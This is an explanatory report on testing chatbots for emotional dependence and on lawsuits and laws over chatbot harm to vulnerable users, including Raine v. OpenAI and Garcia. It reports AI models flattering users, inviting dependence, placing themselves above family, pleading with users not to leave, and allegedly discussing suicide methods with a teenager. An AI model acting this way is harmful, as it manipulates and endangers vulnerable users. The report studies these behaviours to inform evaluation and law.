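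These rates are much higher than a user would see in ordinary conversation, because Huang and colleagues kept only checks that at least one of three older models had failed. They are still useful for comparing models, since every model answers the same messages.

The researchers also tested 16 models on 229 longer conversations, with two to five messages from a real user. Grok-4.7 broke at least one rule in 39% of these, compared with 32% of the opening messages. The models ranked in a similar order, but Claude Opus 4.6 fell from sixth place to fourteenth, mainly because it flattered users and imitated human speech far more often later in a conversation.

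At each turn, however, the model under test continues the original conversation with ChatGPT, so the user never reacts to its replies. This keeps the comparison fair but excludes the feedback between user and chatbot that seems to matter in delusional spirals. Huang and colleagues describe a broken rule as behaviour that earlier research links to risk, not as proof of harm.

### ImpactBench and a user who pushes back

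*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated user that reacts to the chatbot. Claude Sonnet 5 plays a teenager or an adult for up to six turns, and GPT-5.6 Luna judges whether the chatbot showed a particular behaviour. The test covers 809 behaviours in areas from privacy to learning, and the researchers ran it on ten models.

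One part of it, with 15 behaviours, concerns emotional dependence. Three are desirable, such as encouraging healthy ways of coping. The other 12 are undesirable, such as expressing love, using pet names, asking for secrets or claiming to understand the user as nobody else does. On average, the models showed the desirable behaviours in 62.8% of conversations and avoided the undesirable ones in only 35.0%. Claude Sonnet 5 avoided them most often, in 59.7% of conversations. In almost every conversation, the model said something that invited the user to come back or keep talking.

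The low scores partly reflect how hard the simulated user pushes. It secretly aims to make the chatbot fail, and expert reviewers thought it applied significant or extreme pressure in 61 of 86 conversations. In one conversation, it played a woman who felt that her sister hadn't listened to her. Gemini 3.7 Flash at first distinguished its replies from human understanding. When pressed to compare itself with the sister, it called itself a "much cleaner, more responsive outlet than a flawed human conversation". The model was responsible for that reply, but the conversation doesn't show how often real users would prompt it.

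Claude Sonnet 5 played the user in every conversation, including those in which it was also the chatbot. As the chatbot, it may handle its own style more easily than another model's, which would inflate its score. Yan and colleagues avoided this by never using the same model for both roles. GPT-5.6 Luna was likewise both the judge and one of the models judged.

A panel of outside experts agreed with the automated judge in 83.3% of the cases where several experts had rated the same conversation. Those cases covered only four behaviours, none from the emotional-dependence part of the test. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did not measure effects on people, and they state that passing such a test does not show that users become less dependent.

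### Developers' own tests

OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance with its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (October 2025), a supplement to the safety report published with GPT-5. In the test, another language model checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's policy on unhealthy emotional dependence or attachment to ChatGPT. The company reported that an update made with the help of more than 170 mental health experts had reduced unsatisfactory replies in sensitive conversations by 65–80%.

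OpenAI made the test part of its standard checks before release with the *GPT-5.1 System Card*. The test's conversations resemble difficult ones from real use, so they are more realistic than those with an invented persona, but the failure rate on them doesn't measure how often the model fails in ordinary use. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, GPT-5.2 scored higher than earlier versions on OpenAI's tests of emotional reliance, self-harm and mental health.

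OpenAI has since added mental health tests with adversarial simulated users, which appear in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) and *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (October 2026). Unlike a fixed set of conversations, simulated users can adapt to the model's replies.

The emotional-reliance score measures whether a model follows OpenAI's policy. It can show that one version breaks the policy less often than another, but it would show that users are less dependent only if breaking the policy is what makes them dependent.

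Transluce, an outside group, published a larger test in August 2026 that simulated over 50,000 conversations between people in a mental health crisis and 77 versions of AI models. To make the simulated users more realistic, Transluce drew on anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how people use ChatGPT and Claude for support. Newer models responded much better to obvious crises but still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as role-play about suicide. Transluce also studied how the interfaces most testers use differ from the apps most people use, which may add their own memory, instructions and safeguards.

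### What a test would need to separate the causes

These tests can show that one model invites a bond more often than another. A test would need several more features to support a claim about why users become attached. These features are inferred from the studies' results, and nobody has shown that a test with all of them would predict attachment in people.

Tests should pair every type of simulated user with every model and report the results for each pair. Otherwise, researchers can't tell whether a model is too warm with everyone or only with lonely people. EUDAIMONIA doesn't measure its users' dispositions, and ImpactBench varies only age. In ImpactBench, the models showed the three desirable behaviours on emotional dependence in 66.7% of conversations with adults and 58.9% with teenagers, but with only 90 conversations in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance.

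Evaluators also need to separate results by type of message. On EUDAIMONIA's real messages, nearly half of which are small talk, GPT-5.4 failed 32.1% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 33.5%. On the rewritten messages, which are more often about personal development, GPT-5.4 failed 35.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 failed 26.5%. Which model looks safer therefore depends on what users talk about. *INTIMA* (2025), a test of companionship behaviour, groups its 368 prompts into four categories of user behaviour, which is a starting point for separating results.

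Simulated conversations should be much longer. ImpactBench stops after six turns and Yan and colleagues stopped after ten exchanges, while conversations in the logs of people with delusions averaged about 82 messages. A test of attachment would also need several sessions, with whatever memory the real product has. But language models that talk to each other for a long time tend to drift from their instructions. If an anxious simulated user has become cheerful by the fortieth message, the chatbot may have reassured it, or the model playing the user may have stopped following its instructions. Researchers could check which by running the same simulated user against a partner that sends only neutral replies.

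Several models should play the user, with separate results for each. A difference between chatbots that appears with every simulator is probably a property of the chatbots. If it appears with only one, it may be a quirk of that simulator, and averaging the results across simulators would hide that.

Finally, simulated users should be able to reproduce existing results from human users. The UK trial is a good test because it used an open-weight model. Simulated users could talk to the model's five versions for twenty sessions and answer the same questions as the human participants. If the simulated users became most attached to the warmest version, although people preferred a milder one, researchers would have little reason to trust simulated reactions to a new model.

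Agreement with one trial wouldn't prove that a test's scores predict attachment. To check whether they do, researchers could choose several models with widely different scores, randomly assign people to use them for a month, and see whether the higher-scoring models produce more attachment. If answers varied as much as in the UK trial, about 320 people per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference in separation distress between any two models.

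## Lawsuits and laws on chatbot harm to vulnerable users

A court has to decide whether one company's product harmed one person, whereas an experiment with hundreds of people per model can estimate how much more attachment one model produces than another. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, one of the best-documented cases, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son Adam died by suicide. No jury has heard the case yet, so the claims below about ChatGPT's part in his death are allegations.

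### What the Raines allege and how OpenAI answers

Adam began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024. Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, filed for his family, alleges that within months it had become his closest confidant, and that it later gave him information about suicide methods and offered to draft a suicide note. The complaint quotes it telling him that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see", whereas it had seen everything and was still his friend. When he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would stop him, it allegedly urged him not to leave one. The alleged behavior resembles that of the hypothetical Anna's chatbot, which set itself above her friends.

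The lawyers blame the design of GPT-4o, including its memory for intimate details, humanlike manner, sycophancy and habit of prolonging conversations. They also blame two changes to the instructions for ChatGPT, which had originally refused to discuss self-harm. In May 2024, they allege, OpenAI told it to help users who raised the subject feel heard and never to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI allegedly removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to take extra care instead. Adam's chats then rose from a few dozen a day in January to more than 300 a day by April, and his messages about self-harm increased tenfold.

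That last claim compares one person, Adam, before and after the February change. He may have talked to ChatGPT more because his condition was getting worse. The lawyers say ChatGPT was already discussing methods with him in January, so the February change can't have started those discussions. The May 2024 change could have, since OpenAI made it before he became a regular user.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that Adam told ChatGPT he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before using it, and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. PC Gamer quotes OpenAI's claim that Adam's "unauthorised" and "unforeseeable" use caused the harm "in whole or in part". OpenAI also cites its terms of use, which require parental consent for users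 under 18 and prohibit self-harm queries, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*.

Both sides' figures need context. By the family's count, reported in Arshad's *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself* (2025), ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did. But a referral to a suicide hotline may also mention suicide, and chatbots usually write longer messages than users do. OpenAI's hundred referrals are also inconclusive, because a referral does little good if the chatbot discusses methods in its next reply. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family quoted the chats selectively. It gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

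A judge coordinated Raine with 11 other lawsuits in February 2026, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports that there were 33 by 1 December. A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. OpenAI argues that it is a service. If that argument succeeds, it would protect OpenAI from strict product liability, which makes a company pay for harm from a defective product even if the company wasn't careless.

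### What the family has to prove

A but-for cause is something without which the harm would not have happened. In Adam's case, the test is whether he would have died if ChatGPT had been designed differently, which is the model contrast applied to one person. The answer depends on the alternative design. His parents' lawyers argue that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm, as they say it did with requests for copyrighted material. Jurors would have to judge whether Adam would have turned to his family or found the same information elsewhere if ChatGPT had cut him off.

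In California, jurors decide whether a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, meaning that it contributed more than trivially. It need not be the only cause, so a user's illness and a chatbot's replies can both qualify, even if their effects overlap. The two contrasts in the invented percentages overlapped in this way, adding up to more than 100%. But a defect normally doesn't count if the same harm would have happened without it, so jurors must still consider the but-for question.

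The family must also show a design defect. Under California's two tests, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Randomised trials could inform the second test. In the UK trial, for example, relationship-seeking versions of a model increased attachment without a detectable gain in emotional or social health. OpenAI could reply that the trial tested a different model on adults, and that a risk to some users must be weighed against GPT-4o's benefits to everyone else.

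Foreseeability concerns whether a reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of use and harm. Adam's lawyers allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some safeguards might not work in longer conversations. The misuse defence also partly undermines itself, because a company that prohibits self-harm queries evidently expects some users to make them.

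The family faces a further obstacle because courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between an earlier wrong and the death. There are exceptions, and the coordinated cases may determine whether one applies when a chatbot encouraged the suicide.

### A user who was already vulnerable

A careless driver who hits a person with brittle bones has to pay for the fractures, even if most people would have had only bruises. Lawyers call this taking the victim as found. Under this rule, OpenAI can't escape liability just by showing that Adam was more easily harmed than other users.

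The rule determines how much harm a defendant must pay for, but only after the family has proved a wrong and a causal link. Even then, the defendant pays only for making an existing condition worse, not for the condition itself. If the evidence showed that Adam would have died at the same time without ChatGPT, his parents would lose on causation, however badly it had behaved.

In some lawsuits, the user's vulnerability is part of the accusation. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man with bipolar disorder who told ChatGPT about intense delusions. He alleges that ChatGPT, lacking proper safeguards, drove him deeper into them and encouraged him to attempt suicide. By his account, the harm came from his illness and the chatbot's replies acting together.

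Comparative fault reduces damages by the injured person's share of the blame. If jurors set damages at $10 million and put 20% of the fault on the user, the company would owe $8 million. Fault means unreasonable conduct, so loneliness and depression don't count, though deliberately evading a safeguard might. Courts generally compare a child's conduct with that of other children of the same age. These percentages are judgements about blame that no experiment can measure.

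Evidence of a user's history can sway jurors for reasons that have little to do with causation. Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials* reports a similar dispute in California, where social media companies and teenagers argued over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenagers' homes. Violence at home is a plausible alternative cause of poor mental health, but hearing about it could also lead jurors to blame only the parents and stop considering what the product contributed.

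### From an average effect to one person

Epidemiologists have a formula for moving from a group's risk to the probability that an exposure caused one person's harm:

probability of causation = (risk ratio − 1) ÷ risk ratio

The risk ratio is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. If a relationship-seeking model raises the share of heavily attached users from 10% to 30%, the risk ratio is 3 and the probability of causation is (3 − 1) ÷ 3, or 67%. Of every 30 attached users, 10 would have become attached anyway and 20 would not. Civil courts usually ask whether a claim is more likely true than not, and the probability of causation passes 50% when the risk ratio is above 2.

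The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The rise from 10% to 30% is an effect of the model and doesn't come from confounding.
- The person resembles the people in the study, and used a similar model in a similar way.
- The model never prevents the harm. If it protected some users, it must have harmed more than 20 of the 30, and 67% becomes a minimum.
- The model doesn't just hasten harm. Someone who would have become attached in November but did so in March counts as a case either way, so the formula misses the model's part.

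Prior risk can change the result in either direction. The first two rows below use the percentages from the invented example, and the third adds a group at very high risk.

| Invented group | Risk with neutral model | Risk with relationship-seeking model | Risk ratio | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low need | 2% | 4% | 2 | 50% |
| High need | 10% | 30% | 3 | 67% |
| Very high prior risk | 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 33% |

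A high-need user has a stronger case than a low-need one, because need multiplies the model's effect. In the last group the model adds the same 20 points, but so many people would have been harmed anyway that the model probably didn't cause the harm to any particular person. A history like Adam's can legitimately help OpenAI if it shows that he would probably have died anyway, and his parents if it shows that he was unusually sensitive to what ChatGPT wrote.

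The UK trial shows how a real average effect can fail to prove an individual case. If 26% of people with a relationship-seeking version had the dependency-like profile and 21% of the others did, the risk ratio would be 1.24 and the probability of causation 19%. Warmth would then have caused the profile in some people, but any one user of a relationship-seeking version who had the profile could show only about a one-in-five chance that warmth caused it. Finding no average effect wouldn't prove that a company's chatbot harmed no one, since a trial can miss a large effect on a few users.

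No such figures exist for suicide, and no ethical experiment could produce them. A court will have to rely on chat logs, medical records, testimony and company documents. Like the logs of people who developed delusions, this evidence can show what the chatbot wrote and when, but the jury still has to judge what would have happened without the chatbot.

### Garcia and the states' lawsuits

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She alleged that he had become deeply attached to a character that took a romantic role with him. Character.AI is made for role-play, while Adam's alleged bond was with a general-purpose assistant that he had first used for homework.

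Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports that the judge let most of Garcia's claims proceed and rejected the company's free speech argument. At that early stage, she also accepted that the app was a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided what caused Sewell's death. The ruling came from a federal court in Florida and doesn't bind the California judge in Raine.

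State attorneys general filed eight separate suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly allege that the company made unfounded claims of safety. They also cite its models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that it tried to manipulate users and build dependency. Florida had sued in June, alleging that OpenAI built ChatGPT to act as a friend or "even romantic partner" to increase engagement and revenue (Shanley, *Florida sues Open AI, Sam Altman*).

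A state suing over deceptive marketing generally has to show that the company's claims were likely to mislead consumers. It doesn't have to prove why any particular user died, so tests of how often a model encourages dependence are more useful here than in Raine. Some legal claims still raise the question of harm. According to EPIC, a privacy group, Florida also wants the court to find that OpenAI breached a duty of care and that its sale of ChatGPT is a public nuisance.

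### What the statutes require

Lawsuits mostly respond to harm after it has happened, but legislators have also written rules for chatbots that apply before harm occurs. These rules differ in whether anyone has to prove that the chatbot affected people.

| Law | What it covers | Proof of effect |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorted behaviour, a decision the person would not otherwise have made, and actual or likely significant harm |
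| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b) | Exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | The aim or effect of distorting behaviour, and actual or likely significant harm |
| California's SB 243 | Disclosure that a companion chatbot is AI, a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and extra protection for minors | None for a breach, but a person who sues must have been injured by it |
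| New York's AI companion law | Reminders that the companion is not human, and a protocol on suicide and self-harm | None |

Article 5 of the EU AI Act has applied since February 2025. Its first prohibition contains something close to a but-for test, because it concerns decisions that a person would not otherwise have made. A regulator therefore needs evidence that a chatbot's manipulation changes people's decisions, as well as evidence that the chatbot tends to manipulate. The hint of "one more thing" changed behaviour by keeping people chatting for another 82 seconds, but an extra minute is hard to call significant harm. The word "purposefully" also leaves room for argument about whether the prohibition covers a plea that a model learned in training and nobody wrote.

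The prohibition on exploiting vulnerability covers only certain kinds of vulnerability. It protects children on the basis of age, and some mental illnesses could count as disabilities, but it does not list loneliness or attachment anxiety, the dispositions that attachment researchers study most.

California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026, after Adam's death. It requires an operator to disclose that a companion chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human. The operator must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires a similar reminder for users of any age.

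These duties are much easier to enforce than a ban on manipulation, because an inspector can check whether a notice appears. But they don't address most of the behaviour in the companion-app audit. An app could disclose that it is AI, refer suicidal users to a hotline and still show other users messages begging them not to leave. The German label experiment suggests that disclosure will reduce closeness only somewhat.

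China's rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026. In a draft published in December 2025, the country's internet regulator told providers not to make inducing dependence a design goal, and not to obstruct users who want to leave a companionship service. The second requirement concerns behaviour, which a regulator could test with simulated goodbyes, much as De Freitas and his colleagues did, but the first depends on what a company intended, which outsiders can rarely discover.

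Another California law, AB 316, took effect in January 2026. A developer sued over harm from its AI can no longer defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. It can still dispute causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was partly at fault.

### Who should be responsible

One position is that responsibility lies with whoever controls the design. In *Litigation Case Study*, the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group, argues that products optimised to harvest intimacy are manipulative and exploitative. A developer can change how a model responds to millions of people, but those people can't simply decide to stop being lonely. The best reply is that a developer's control over a design doesn't show that the design is wrong. Ben's patient Spanish tutor also caused an attachment, and removing every trait someone might become attached to would make the product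 worse for nearly everyone. Control is a better argument against specific behaviours that are easy to remove, such as pleading with users who want to leave.

Others put more weight on what the developer knew, so they think OpenAI's responsibility increased with each of the 377 messages its software flagged. But so few users are in danger that most warnings could be false, as with the detectors of overreliance, and alerting the police or parents each time would do a lot of damage. A developer could also avoid this kind of responsibility by not monitoring at all. Still, a false alarm does little harm if the response is a more careful reply, and hundreds of flags for one person are far stronger evidence than one.

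Defenders of companion chatbots argue that adults should be free to form the bonds they choose. Altman cited the principle of treating "adult users like adults" in October 2025, when he announced that ChatGPT would be able to act more like a friend for people who wanted that. Restrictions can hurt such users, as the grief over Replika and GPT-4o showed. The argument doesn't cover Adam or Sewell, who were minors, but many plaintiffs' relatives were adults. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five people whose families brought wrongful-death claims, and three of the five were adults, aged 23, 26 and 48.

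Freedom is a good reason to let adults have a warm companion, even one that a psychologist would advise against, but it doesn't justify letting the companion deceive them. Carla paid for another month because of a claim that her chatbot would die. If that claim were banned, she would still be free to keep the chatbot for any reason that was true.
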